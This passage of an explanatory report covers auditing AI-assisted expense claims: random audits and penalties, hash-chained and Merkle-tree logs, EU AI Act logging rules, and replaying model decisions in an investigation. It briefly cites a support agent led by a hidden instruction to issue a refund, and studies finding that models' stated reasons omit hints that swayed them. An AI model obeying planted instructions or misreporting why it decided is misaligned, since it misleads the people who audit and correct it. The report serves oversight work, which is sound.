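Because people in these models respond only to the average loss, a company can deter lying equally well with many mild penalties or a few severe ones. The two approaches differ in how they affect honest people whom an audit wrongly finds guilty. Suppose deterrence works perfectly, so all 10,000 submissions are honest claims for $240 dinners. The company audits at random, its audits would detect any lie, and 1% of audits of honest people wrongly find them guilty.

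| Submissions audited | Penalty that just deters | Honest people punished | Loss to each | Total loss to honest people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | $240 | 50 | $480 | $24,000 |
| 2,000 | $960 | 20 | $1,200 | $24,000 |
| 200 | $11,760 | 2 | $12,000 | $24,000 |

Each of them loses the $240 as well as the penalty. The total is the same in every row, but a $12,000 loss can ruin someone, while most people can absorb $480. The company, however, saves 4,800 audits by moving from the first row to the last. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove a general version of this. A firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers the highest penalty it may impose and as little detection as possible. Someone who weighs everyone's welfare, and counts harm as growing faster than the penalty, would choose a milder penalty and more audits.

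Das and colleagues conclude that raising penalties can only help the operator and society, which seems to contradict this. The results differ because Das and colleagues assume that an audit never finds an honest person guilty, so in their model a harsher penalty falls only on liars. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's assumption that audits can make this mistake fits expenses better, because employees lose receipts and restaurants misprint dates.

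They also show that, once audits are frequent enough to deter lying, more audits only add false accusations. If the company audits much more than that, honest people stop applying. This can happen surprisingly early when the sums are small. Suppose the company treats every flag as proof, so an honest employee has a 5% chance of losing their claim and paying $960. Someone who is owed $40 for a taxi then loses $10 on average by claiming it, and may well pay for the taxi themselves. The company could mistake the drop in claims for a drop in fraud.

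For this reason, a suspicion score should decide only whom to check. The penalty should depend on what the check finds.

### When checking costs more than it is worth

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) analysed a case in which two people share a risk but only one of them can see the outcome. The other can learn it only through a check that costs something but is always accurate.

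If nobody checks a report, the payment cannot depend on it, because the informed person would always make whichever report suits them best. Under a fixed checking rule, Townsend's best contract therefore has the informed person pay a fixed amount without a check when things go well. When things go badly enough, they ask for a check, and the payment depends on what it finds. This explains why insurance policies have deductibles, since an insurer that pays nothing for small losses has no need to inspect them.

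An employer can apply the same reasoning to travel meals by paying a flat $60 for each day away, without requiring receipts. An employee who spends $25 keeps the rest and gains nothing by inventing a dinner. The company overpays frugal travellers and still has to confirm that the trip took place, but checking the airline or hotel booking costs far less than examining every meal. A flat rate suits client dinners less well because their cost varies widely and the company wants to know who attended.

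Townsend then showed that a fixed checking rule can be wasteful. If a contract requires a check whenever someone reports a bad outcome, a person who had a good outcome would lose more than a trivial amount by lying. The chance of a check can therefore fall somewhat below 100% before lying becomes worthwhile. Each avoided check saves its cost, and the person who reported honestly is better off. In the dinner example, auditing everything with perfect recognition costs a liar $960 on average, much more than is needed to deter lying. The company could audit just over 20% at random, and a liar would still lose money on average.

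The minimum audit rate depends on the largest loss a liar can face. Townsend notes that if this loss had no limit, checks could become almost arbitrarily rare. This assumes perfect checks, which never penalize honest people. If checks can be wrong, an honest person could suffer that loss.

More recent theory also favours random checks when their number is limited. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies how to divide a good among people who all want as much as possible, when the person dividing it can check only some of them. The best scheme combines targeted random audits with changes to how much people receive.

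### Why some audits should be random

If the company audits only the 670 submissions with the highest scores, employees can learn what raises a score. They can notice, for example, that every dinner over $200 gets a phone call, and invent dinners for $190. The loan officers adjusted in the same way when they ran extra trials near the cutoff. Employees can't learn how to avoid a random draw, as long as ordinary code makes the draw after they submit.

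However, random audits need to be fairly common to deter people who know how to avoid a flag. If the company audits 5% of the 9,330 unflagged submissions and its audits always detect a lie, someone who invents a $240 dinner and isn't flagged has a 5% chance of being caught. With a $960 penalty, they still gain $180 on average. To eliminate that gain, the company would have to audit 20% of unflagged submissions, or about 1,870, or raise the penalty to $4,560.

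The company can estimate how common false submissions are by auditing a random sample. The flagged submissions alone can't provide this estimate, because the detector picked them for looking suspicious, and about 27% of them are false. If the company audits 500 of the 10,000 submissions at random and finds 10 false ones, its best estimate of the base rate is 2%, and the true rate is probably between 1% and 4%. It can then use this estimate in the formula for correct flags instead of a guess.

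Measuring what the detector misses takes more work, because only 20 of the 9,330 unflagged submissions are false and a random sample of 500 would contain about one. Most companies would need to pool several months of audits to learn much about the missed cases. They should still do it, because a score trained only on submissions it flagged gets no examples of the lies it missed. If the company has mostly investigated night-shift staff, most of its confirmed lies will come from them, and the next version of the score may rate filing late at night as even more suspicious.

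Random audits count only the lies that auditors recognise. If auditors recognise half, a true rate of 2% will be measured as 1%. The company can estimate the share they recognise by planting false submissions in the audit and counting how many the auditors find. If they find half, the company can double the measured rate. This correction works only if the planted lies resemble the real ones, and the company can plant only the kinds of lies it has thought of.

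### What happened when Denmark audited at random

The best evidence on random audits comes from a study of Danish taxpayers, *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011). The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. Some filers also received letters threatening an audit, and the stated probability varied between letters.

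The experiment could separate income that only the taxpayer reports from income that a third party, such as an employer, also reports to the tax authority. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010) summarises the main conclusion that tax evasion is low in advanced economies more because third-party reporting makes cheating difficult than because people are morally reluctant to cheat. By the same reasoning, an employer is better protected by getting card transactions from the bank than by relying on its staff's good character.

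The results for self-reported income are closer to the case of the old friend's dinner. Kleven and colleagues found that people who had been audited later reported substantially more of this income, apparently because they now thought detection was more likely. The letters also increased the income people reported, and the increase was larger when the letters stated a higher probability of an audit. A believable threat of an audit can therefore change what people report even when no third party supplies a matching figure.

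An employer might get a similar effect by announcing that it will audit one client dinner in five, but it has less power to back up the threat. A tax authority can demand a business's books and impose legal penalties, whereas an expenses auditor who looks into the dinner with the old friend will find every record in order. The announcement may work for a while on employees who don't know how little an audit can reveal, but an employee whose false claim has passed an audit has good reason to expect the next one to pass too. The employer can avoid this by asking the client about the dinner in some of the audits.

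## What a log must record and how it is kept intact

An auditor who phones a client in March about a dinner in November needs a log that records exactly what the employee told the company's assistant in November and what the assistant did about it. Engineers often design logs to diagnose crashes, and such logs may contain little information about why the software paid for the dinner.

### Questions the log has to answer

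The fields follow from the questions that someone is likely to ask later.

| Question | What to record |
| --- | --- |
| Who said what, and when? | The user's account, the time, the typed text, and the original file with its hash |
| How did the software read it? | The extracted text and each separate claim |
| What did anyone check? | The verification status of each claim and the records retrieved |
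| What did the model have before it? | The complete context, in order |
| Which system made the decision? | The versions of the model, its instructions, the policy and the extraction software, with their settings |
| What did it do? | The output, and every tool call with its details and result |
| What happened before and after? | Abandoned attempts, and any human approval, override or correction |

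Published guidance recommends much the same. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers of agents to record inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and the plans an agent rejected. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) adds human approvals, overrides and corrections. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls for a single traceable chain from the user's request to the final action. In an expense system, a submission number on every record would provide this chain, allowing an auditor to trace a payment in payroll back to the photograph that supported it.

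The operator needs both the photograph and the text extracted from it. If the log holds only the text "$240", nobody can tell afterwards whether the employee forged that amount or the software misread "$204". The file's hash lets an investigator confirm that the stored photograph is the one the employee uploaded.

Lookups that found nothing belong in the log too, as do errors and results that a tool cut short.

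The Singapore Consensus also asks for reasoning traces, including how retrieved information influenced a decision. These traces are worth keeping, but Madiraju's tests showed that a model can misstate where a figure came from, so the record of a lookup should come from the software that ran it.

### The dinner as a log entry

Suppose the company has no access to its employees' card transactions and pays for client meals under $500 on the strength of a receipt. On Monday 16 November 2026, the employee submits a fake receipt that dates the dinner to the previous Thursday. The log entry might look like this, with each hash cut to four characters:

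| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Entry and time | 48,213; 16 November 2026, 9:14:07 a.m. |
| User | Employee 3071, logged in through the company account |
| Original file | Photograph of a receipt, in encrypted storage; hash 7c1e |
| Typed text | "dinner with client, four people" |
| Extracted text | Restaurant name; 12 November 2026; $240.00 (extraction software, version 5.2) |
| Claim: not on leave on 12 November | Confirmed by the leave system |
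| Claim: not already paid | Confirmed by a search of earlier submissions and payments |
| Claim: the employee paid the restaurant $240 | Unchecked; source is the receipt |
| Claim: a client was at the table | Unchecked; source is the typed text |
| Records retrieved | The leave record for 12 November; 14 earlier payments, complete list |
| Model and settings | Exact model version; randomness setting 0.2; instructions, version 31; policy, version 12 |
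| Context | Full text and image as sent to the model; hash a90b |
| Output | "Approve", with the model's written reasons |
| Tool calls | Order to payroll for $240, accepted at 9:14:15 a.m. |
| Earlier attempts | Entry 48,209, at 9:06 a.m.: same restaurant and amount, dated 11 November; refused because the employee was on leave that day |
| Human action | None |
| Previous entry's hash | e3d5 |
| This entry's hash | 51f8 |

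The "unchecked" labels show that the only evidence for the $240 was a picture and the employee's word. Nothing in the log shows that the employee invented the dinner. The line recording the refused attempt is probably the most useful. The software may have misread the date in the first photograph, or the employee may have changed the date after learning that the first one fell during their leave. A person who can see both pictures has a fair chance of telling which happened.

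Nobody should edit this entry, even to correct it. If a manager cancels the payment on Tuesday, the software adds a new entry with the manager's name, the reason and a reference to 48,213.

### When only the prompt and the answer remain

A company might instead keep only the last text it sent to the model and the model's reply. For the dinner, that text would contain the policy, the typed note and a few fields, including "amount: 240.00" and "on leave: no". The reply would be "Approve".

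The first attempt would be missing, just as the European bank's official systems kept only the last of the loan officers' trials. The photographs would be missing too, so nobody could check the two dates. "On leave: no" might have come from the leave system or from something the employee typed. The reply doesn't show whether a payment order went out once, twice or not at all. If the developer has since updated the model under the same name, nobody will know which version approved the dinner.

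What remains is good evidence that the assistant applied the policy correctly to the facts it was given, which nobody was disputing.

Logs can also lose information because many chat systems let users edit an earlier message and get a new answer, which splits the conversation into branches. An employee might type "dinner with a friend", read the refusal, and edit the message to "dinner with client". If the log stores only the branch on screen, the original message is lost. *VCT* (2026), which proposes a way to record conversations with language models, notes that traditional secure logs do not capture legitimate branches and deletions. Its method treats each request and its response as a single unit that carries the hash of the previous unit. Two versions of a message can then follow the same earlier unit, and both stay in the record.

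### How a hash chain exposes a change

A complete log is of little use if someone can change it undetected. An administrator might alter an entry to help a friend, an intruder might do it to hide a payment, and a company might do it to make its evidence look stronger in a dispute with a dismissed employee. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable, though it doesn't prevent them.

The usual method is a hash chain. The software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash of the one before:

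h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. To follow the arithmetic by hand, take a toy hash function that multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the amount of the expense, and keeps the last three digits. If the starting value is 500, a log of three expenses looks like this:

| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Dinner, $240 | 31 × 500 + 240 = 15,740 | 740 |
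| 2. Taxi, $35 | 31 × 740 + 35 = 22,975 | 975 |
| 3. Lunch, $90 | 31 × 975 + 90 = 30,315 | 315 |

Suppose someone changes the dinner to $420. A checking program repeats the calculation, gets 920 instead of the stored 740, and reports a mismatch at entry 1. If the person also replaces the 740 with 920, the mismatch moves to entry 2, where the program now gets 555 instead of 975. To remove the mismatch, they have to recalculate every later hash, which leaves the log ending in 295. The false log is then consistent, and only someone who had written down the original final hash, 315, could detect the change.

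Deleting the taxi entry would also cause a mismatch, because the lunch's hash depends on it. But deleting the lunch entry would cause no mismatch, because nothing comes after it and the shorter chain correctly ends in 975. Again, only a copy of the 315 would reveal the deletion.

The toy function is too weak for real use because it would miss changes such as $240 to $1,240, which both produce 740. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a working version that uses SHA-256, a standard hash function with about 10⁷⁷ possible results. The working version's starting value is the word "GENESIS", and its checking program reports the position of the first mismatch.

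*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a similar chain for the decisions of a system that controls what agents may do. Each entry also has a number, so the checker can distinguish a gap in the numbering from an altered entry or a link to the wrong previous entry. Each entry must be in a standard format before the software hashes it. Otherwise, a program that wrote "240.0" where another had written "240.00" would set off a false alarm.

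Some logs also use a secret key that changes as entries accumulate. VCT traces the idea to Schneier and Kelsey, who combined such keys with a hash chain. If the software destroys each old key, an intruder who takes over the server at 3 p.m. can't alter the morning's entries without detection, though they can write whatever they like from then on. This protects less against the company itself, which could have kept a copy of the first key.

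### Proving one entry among a million

Suppose the dismissed employee and the company go before a tribunal, which already has the log's last hash from a trustworthy source. To prove with a hash chain that entry 48,213 belongs to that log, the company has to supply every later entry so the tribunal can recalculate the last hash. In a log of a million entries, the company would have to hand over more than 950,000, most of which record other people's expenses.

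A Merkle tree avoids this. The software builds it as follows:

1. It hashes every entry separately.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves half as many.
3. It repeats this until only one is left, the top hash.

If a log has four entries with hashes A, B, C and D, its top hash is H(H(A, B), H(C, D)). To prove that the second entry is in the log, the company supplies the entry, A and H(C, D). The tribunal hashes the entry to get B, computes H(A, B), combines the result with H(C, D), and compares the answer with the top hash it already has. If the company had altered the entry, B would be different and the top hashes would not match.

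The proof needed two hashes for four entries. Each doubling of the log adds one more, so a log of about a million (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof. The tribunal sees the disputed dinner in full but only hashes for everyone else's entries.

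The same structure allows a consistency proof, which shows that today's top hash covers all the entries that last month's did, unchanged and in the same order, plus any added since. Certificate Transparency relies on both kinds of proof. Its public logs cover billions of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

### Leaving the top hash with someone else

All of this depends on the tribunal getting the right top hash. If the company keeps the only copy, it can change the dinner to $420, rebuild the whole tree and present a new top hash that matches. aiAuthZ has the same limit, since a rewrite by someone with access to its whole table can be detected only if an earlier hash exists elsewhere.

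The company can solve this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party. This could be its external auditor, a timestamping service that signs the hash along with the time, or a storage service that lets nobody overwrite the hash before a set date. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) anchors its hashes on a blockchain. The outside party receives only the 32-byte hash, so it can't read the log entries.

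Who that party should be depends on who might be involved in a dispute. Agent Flight Recorder notes that AWS CloudTrail, Amazon's log of activity in its cloud, protects the log's integrity but requires trust in Amazon. That is reasonable for most companies unless their dispute is with Amazon, in which case the protection is useless. A dispute over an expense log is more likely to involve the employer, so one of the employer's own departments is a poor place to deposit the hash.

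Deposits also leave gaps. If the company deposits a hash every midnight, someone can alter the 9:14 a.m. entry at any time before midnight without contradicting a deposited hash. Hourly deposits shorten the gap. The company could also give the employee the entry's hash as soon as they submit it, and an honest employee would have good reason to keep it.

These methods can show at most that the record has not changed since the company deposited the hash, not that its entries are true. Entry 48,213 would pass every check described here even though the dinner never happened, because the company faithfully recorded the false claim.

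They can't show that the company logged everything, either. If the software never logged the attempt at 9:06 a.m., the chain of hashes is still intact. The company can reduce this risk by having the upload page assign each submission a number before the model sees it, so that an unlogged attempt leaves a gap. It can also compare the log with the bank's list of payments to find payments that have no entry. That comparison won't find an unlogged refusal, because a refused claim never leads to a payment.

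### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These are mostly systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and systems in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A company that builds and uses its own CV screener can be both.

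*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and monitor its operation. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the input that produced a match. According to *Record keeping*, a technical guide, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

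A provider could therefore argue that its CV screener complies even if the log never records whether anyone verified an applicant's degree. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a stricter reading, under which logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation or poor oversight. The point about failures is convincing. When Seymour gave in over the forged board minutes, for instance, oversight failed in a way that no single output would explain. It is less clear whether Article 12 already requires records of roles, delegation and oversight, since its wording leaves the choice of events fairly open.

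Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19, reproduced on the unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the provider's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's. Six months is a short time for detecting false data whose effects emerge slowly. Someone who claims for an invented $240 dinner every month will have collected $1,440 by the time the first entry can be deleted, and the European bank's researchers needed a year of repayments to see which loans had gone bad.

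Article 26 also makes deployers responsible for the relevance of input data, but only where they control that data. This seems to exclude whatever an applicant types.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, citing delays in preparing technical standards and appointing national authorities. It left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged.

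| System | Duties apply from |
| --- | --- |
| High-risk under Annex III, such as CV screening | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk under Annex I, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Already on the market, but intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Under the exemption for existing systems, a CV screener that goes on sale in November 2027 can stay outside the logging rules for as long as its design doesn't change significantly, and so can later copies of it. How long the exemption lasts may depend largely on whether replacing the language model inside the screener counts as a significant change.

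### Which business decisions the duty covers

The Act will cover only some of the decisions in which users lie. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists software that scores or ranks job applicants as high-risk. A tool that only looks up an applicant's licence in an official register and reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed" is exempt, because it performs a narrow procedural task. The exemption seems sensible, but the law may then not require a log of the check most likely to expose a false qualification, though an employer that takes logging seriously would keep one anyway.

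Annex III, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also covers decisions on essential public benefits, the creditworthiness of individuals, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The credit item excludes systems used to detect financial fraud. The insurance item concerns pricing and doesn't mention systems that decide claims, such as whether to pay for a stolen bicycle.

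The closest of the Commission's employment examples to an expense assistant is a travel-planning tool, which the Commission does not consider high-risk because it does not affect the distribution of work, performance evaluations, careers or dismissals. An assistant that only approves dinners is probably not high-risk either. One that scores employees for honesty and passes the scores to managers looks much more like a system for monitoring staff, which may well be high-risk. The AI Act may therefore not require a log of the $240 dinner until the company starts using it to judge the employee, though accounting and tax rules may require the receipt anyway.

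Under Articles 19 and 26, banks and other financial institutions must keep AI logs with the documentation that EU financial services law already requires, so that law can set a longer retention period. In the United States, a 2022 amendment to the Securities and Exchange Commission's record-keeping rule lets broker-dealers choose between storage that nobody can overwrite and an audit trail from which they can recreate any record somebody has changed or deleted. The rule applies to an AI assistant's messages only when they are a kind of record it covers, such as business communications.

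### Standards that are nearly finished

Technical standards should eventually supply some of the detail that Article 12 lacks. The main international one is ISO/IEC 24970, which sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had reached its final draft, and the StandICT catalogue still lists it at that stage under its title, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. DIN, the German standards body, already calls it ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, but the German version is also still a draft.

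The European standards organisations are preparing a companion standard, CEN/CLC's *prEN 18229-1*, with the AI Act in mind. It went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027. That would leave providers of CV screeners about six months to adapt before their duties under the Act begin. A company building a log now can reasonably start from the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, but will probably have to change some field names later.

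### How long to keep it

Data-protection law overrides the AI Act's six-month minimum where the two conflict. Under the amending regulation, the Act does not affect the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, with narrow exceptions. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period for such a log, but it requires a company to collect only the personal data its purpose needs and to keep that data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. The company therefore has to justify what it logs and how long it keeps it.

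A company has good reasons to keep a lot in the log. It can detect a reused receipt only if it still has the earlier submission, and some patterns of lying take a year to show. Honest employees benefit too, since someone accused in July of inventing a dinner the previous November may have thrown away the paper receipt, and the photograph in the log could be their best defence.

There are also strong reasons to keep less. A year of receipts shows where an employee spent their evenings and with whom, and a pharmacy receipt from a business trip may reveal an illness. Clients who appear in these records never agreed to be included. A manager may also want to use the log for something else, such as finding out which employees have had lunch with a union representative. The Commission warns that AI systems used to monitor performance and behaviour may undermine the rights to privacy and data protection.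 Employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before they use a high-risk system at work, but giving notice does not make surveillance proportionate.

Abandoned attempts are the hardest case, because they are highly informative but recording them is rather intrusive. A sensible place to draw the line is when the system answers, since employees can't adjust a submission to a refusal they haven't seen. The company has little reason to record a sentence that an employee typed and deleted before then.

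A single retention period for the whole entry would be either too long for the photograph or too short for the decision. A company could divide the dinner's entry roughly like this:

| Part of the entry | How long to keep it |
| --- | --- |
| Text typed and deleted before submission | Not recorded |
| Photograph, typed text and full context | One year, or until any dispute ends |
| Restaurant, date, total and receipt number, for finding duplicates | Three years |
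| Decision, amount and verification statuses | As long as accounting rules require |

These periods are illustrative. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends similar tools, namely redaction, retention limits and summaries in place of full records, because records of an agent's actions can contain sensitive information.

aiAuthZ can delete sensitive content from a log entry without breaking the hash chain. It encrypts the content and stores it separately from the data that goes into the chain. The entry's hash covers the decision and a hash of the content, but not the content itself, so the checking program can recompute the entry's hash after the content is deleted. When the retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted content, marks the entry as redacted and records the redaction in the chain. The content is then unrecoverable, but the chain still proves what the decision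 was.

Hashing alone does not protect short fields. Anyone who has the hash of an amount under $500 can find the amount by hashing all 50,000 possibilities, one for each cent. The software should add a long random value to each field before hashing it, and later delete that value along with the content, including any copies in backups. Even then, the entry links employee 3071 to a decision on a particular day, so it remains personal data.

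The Singapore Consensus also recommends giving users a way to inspect what an agent did on their behalf. An employee who can see their own entry may notice that the software read a $204 dinner as $240. The company can show the extracted text and the decision but withhold the verification statuses to avoid coaching dishonest employees. However, an employee in the EU may have a legal right to ask for more of their own data.

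Erasure also needs an exception for open cases. Suppose the photograph of the 12 November receipt is due for deletion after a year. If an auditor becomes suspicious in month 11, someone with the authority to suspend deletion for that employee's entries can still save it, and must record the reason in the log. By month 13 the photograph will be gone, and an auditor will find only an intact chain and an approval for $240.

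## Investigating a suspected manipulation

Suppose the $240 dinner comes up in a random audit in March 2027. The auditor asks the employee which client came, then calls that client at the number in the company's own customer records. The client remembers no dinner. This alone doesn't prove anything, because people forget dinners and the employee may have given the wrong name.

The log can't show whether the dinner happened, since everything in it about the dinner came from the employee. The employee now says they paid in cash, so there is no card transaction to look for, but the restaurant's till should still have a record of the bill. The auditor calls the restaurant on a phone number from a public directory, and the restaurant finds no bill with that receipt number and none for $240 that week. A restaurant that hides its takings would give the same answer, but together with the client's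 answer, this is good evidence that the dinner never happened.

### Running the decision again

The auditor next tests whether the false claim changed the decision, using replay, which means running a logged decision again, unchanged or with one input altered. After checking that the assistant still approves the unchanged submission, the auditor runs two versions of it 50 times each. Both contain all the model's input from November, plus one line from the restaurant. The line gives only the opening hours in the first version, and in the second it truthfully says that the restaurant has no record of the bill. The first version serves as a control, because any added note might make a model more cautious.

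Deleting the receipt would be a poor test, because the assistant should refuse a meal without a receipt whether or not anyone ate it.

The results might look like this:

| Version | Approved | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As submitted, with the opening hours | 46 of 50 (92%) | 81% to 97% |
| With the restaurant's answer | 4 of 50 (8%) | 3% to 19% |
| Difference | 84 percentage points | 69 to 91 points |

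These are Wilson intervals, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend for small samples. The more common normal approximation usually understates the uncertainty. If all 50 runs ended in approval, it would put the approval rate at 100% with no uncertainty, whereas the Wilson interval would run from 93% to 100%.

A difference of 84 points is far too large to be due to chance. If the approvals had been 28 against 22, the interval would run from −7 to 30 points, and the auditor could conclude very little.

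The result also helps estimate whether the single approval in November depended on the lie. Even if every approval given the truth would also have occurred given the lie, at least 84 of every 92 approvals given the lie, or 91%, depended on it.

Comparing approvals sometimes misses the effect of a lie. If the employee had doubled a real $120 bill, the assistant would probably approve both amounts equally often, and the lie would change only the amount paid.

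Two lies in one submission complicate the test. If the employee had also typed that the finance director approved the dinner, and either lie alone would have secured the payment, correcting just one would change nothing. The auditor might then wrongly conclude that neither mattered. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a system that attributes harm among AI agents, gives each of two such causes a responsibility grade of one half. If the assistant needed both lies to approve the payment, correcting either would stop it, and each would seem wholly responsible. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) handles this case with the Shapley value, which averages a cause's effect over all combinations of the others and here assigns half the responsibility to each lie. The auditor should therefore run the submission with both lies, with each one alone, and with neither.

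Shah mainly studies how to find which step of an agent's work caused a failure. In one example, a support agent reads a hidden instruction, decides to give a refund and then issues it. The last step only carries out the decision. Shah's software has the model choose again at one step, reruns everything after it many times and compares the outcomes. Because a new choice at an early step also leads to new choices at later ones, even an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. The software therefore picks the latest step at which a new choice still changes the result. Shah validated it on artificial cases with known answers. The easier method, asking a language model to read the transcript and name the step, was right only about 14% of the time on a benchmark Shah cites.

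*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser rule, under which a step is responsible if at least one of several replacements changes the outcome. That rule would be risky in the dinner case, because if the assistant refuses the submission 8% of the time anyway, ten reruns with no meaningful change would produce at least one refusal 57% of the time.

### When a faithful replay is impossible

An investigator who tries in March to replay a decision from November may find that the model has been retired. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, reports that Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and OpenAI at least six months for generally available ones. After the shutdown, all requests to the model fail. Anthropic has committed to preserving retired models' weights, but customers cannot run them. Kim also estimates that 82% of the software changes that moved applications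 off retired models came after the shutdown, so a company could easily lose the ability to replay past decisions before anyone thinks about it.

Open models are safer for later replay only if the company keeps its own copy. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested eight open models through a commercial service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. Replaying the dinner claim on a successor model shows what the successor would do, which helps prevent the next false claim but is weak evidence about this one.

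The company's records will have changed too. If the assistant searches for earlier payments again in March, it will find the $240 it paid in November and refuse the dinner as a duplicate, in both versions. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes such a live rerun from a controlled replay, in which the software supplies stored answers. The model may make a query it didn't make in November, so the auditor needs a rule for queries with no stored answer. The auditor also has to disconnect the payment tool, or the 50 approvals would send the employee $12,000.

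Hosted models' outputs vary from run to run, even with identical inputs. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis that attributes this mainly to changing load on the provider's servers, which changes how many requests the hardware processes together. *Audita* treats a replay as exact only if the model weights are fixed and the runs are made one at a time on an otherwise idle server. A replay on a hosted model gives a statistical estimate.

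Three matching reruns prove little. If the assistant approves the dinner 90% of the time, three reruns will all agree 73% of the time, but eight will all agree only 43% of the time.

Reruns can also reach the same decision by different routes. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran 100 invented financial cases three times each on GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. On average, about 95% of a case's runs on Terra and 94% on Sonnet 5 gave its most common decision, but only 52% and 45% followed its most common sequence of tool calls, with the same inputs and results. In one case, Sonnet 5 made the same decision in all three runs, although one run searched for earlier fixes with a slightly different term and found none, while the other two found an entry. For the dinner, the auditor should check whether the 46 approvals all followed the same lookups as the one in November.

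Finally, the log may be missing an input the model received. Comparing runs may not reveal this. When Khatchadourian deleted the same tool calls from every record in a set of runs, the records still matched perfectly. If the photograph is missing, the auditor can rerun the model on the extracted text, but the result applies only to the text.

### A lie, a mistake or a fault in the system

The replay can show that a false fact mattered, but not whether the employee knew it was false. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan give investigators a way to start in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). They separate bad information in an agent's surroundings from the agent's own errors in observing, understanding, deciding and acting. For the dinner, the useful comparisons are these:

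| Possible explanation | What to compare in the log |
| --- | --- |
| The software misread the receipt | The photograph and the extracted text |
| The model invented the fact | The model's output and everything it had before it |
| The employee made a mistake | The photograph, the typed text and any later correction |
| The employee lied | Successive attempts, their times and the refusals between them |

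Both photographs show $240, so neither the software nor the model produced that figure. If the model had invented it, the auditor could replace it with the correct amount at the step where it first appeared and rerun the later steps. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) uses this method to test whether an invented fact caused a wrong result.

The dates are stronger evidence. The system refused the first photograph because of the employee's leave, and the second arrived minutes later with the same receipt number but a date one day later. If the restaurant had reissued a misdated receipt, it would have a bill with the new date. It has no such bill, so somebody almost certainly altered the image.

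The employee may not have altered the date. A colleague could have used an unlocked computer, or the employee could have told their own AI assistant to get the dinner approved without asking how it would do so. In the second case, the employee might not know about the altered date but would know there had been no dinner.

Intent is harder to establish when somebody types $240 for a $204 meal. One such error is weak evidence of intent. But if honest errors are equally likely to go either way, the chance that ten would all favour the employee is about 1 in 1,000. The auditor should also count errors in the company's favour, and allow for some that nobody reported.

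### Why the model's explanation is weak evidence

The logged reasons the model gave in November are not reliable evidence of how it reached its decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model generates an explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it reached that answer. It may write "approved because the receipt is valid" because approvals usually come with such sentences.

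Tests with hints suggest that a model's stated reasons can omit what influenced its answer. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that when researchers slip the correct answer into a question, models often invent a derivation for it and don't mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%. A false statement such as "the finance director approved this" could similarly sway an assistant without appearing in its reasons.

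*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that such explanations still help predict what a model will do in other cases. For the best models, they corrected roughly a third of the predictions that were wrong without them. The auditor can use the stated reasons to choose which fact to alter in a replay. Asking the assistant in March why it approved the dinner is less useful, because it has no memory of the November run and can only guess from the log.

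### What the accused employee is owed

Before reaching a finding, the company should secure the evidence, tell the employee what it suspects and let them answer. The employee should see both photographs, the client's and restaurant's answers, and the replay results, with other people's data removed. They should also be able to propose a different replay, because the result can depend on what the replay alters. The reviewer needs the authority to clear the employee. If that happens, the company should correct the record and any suspicion score based on it.

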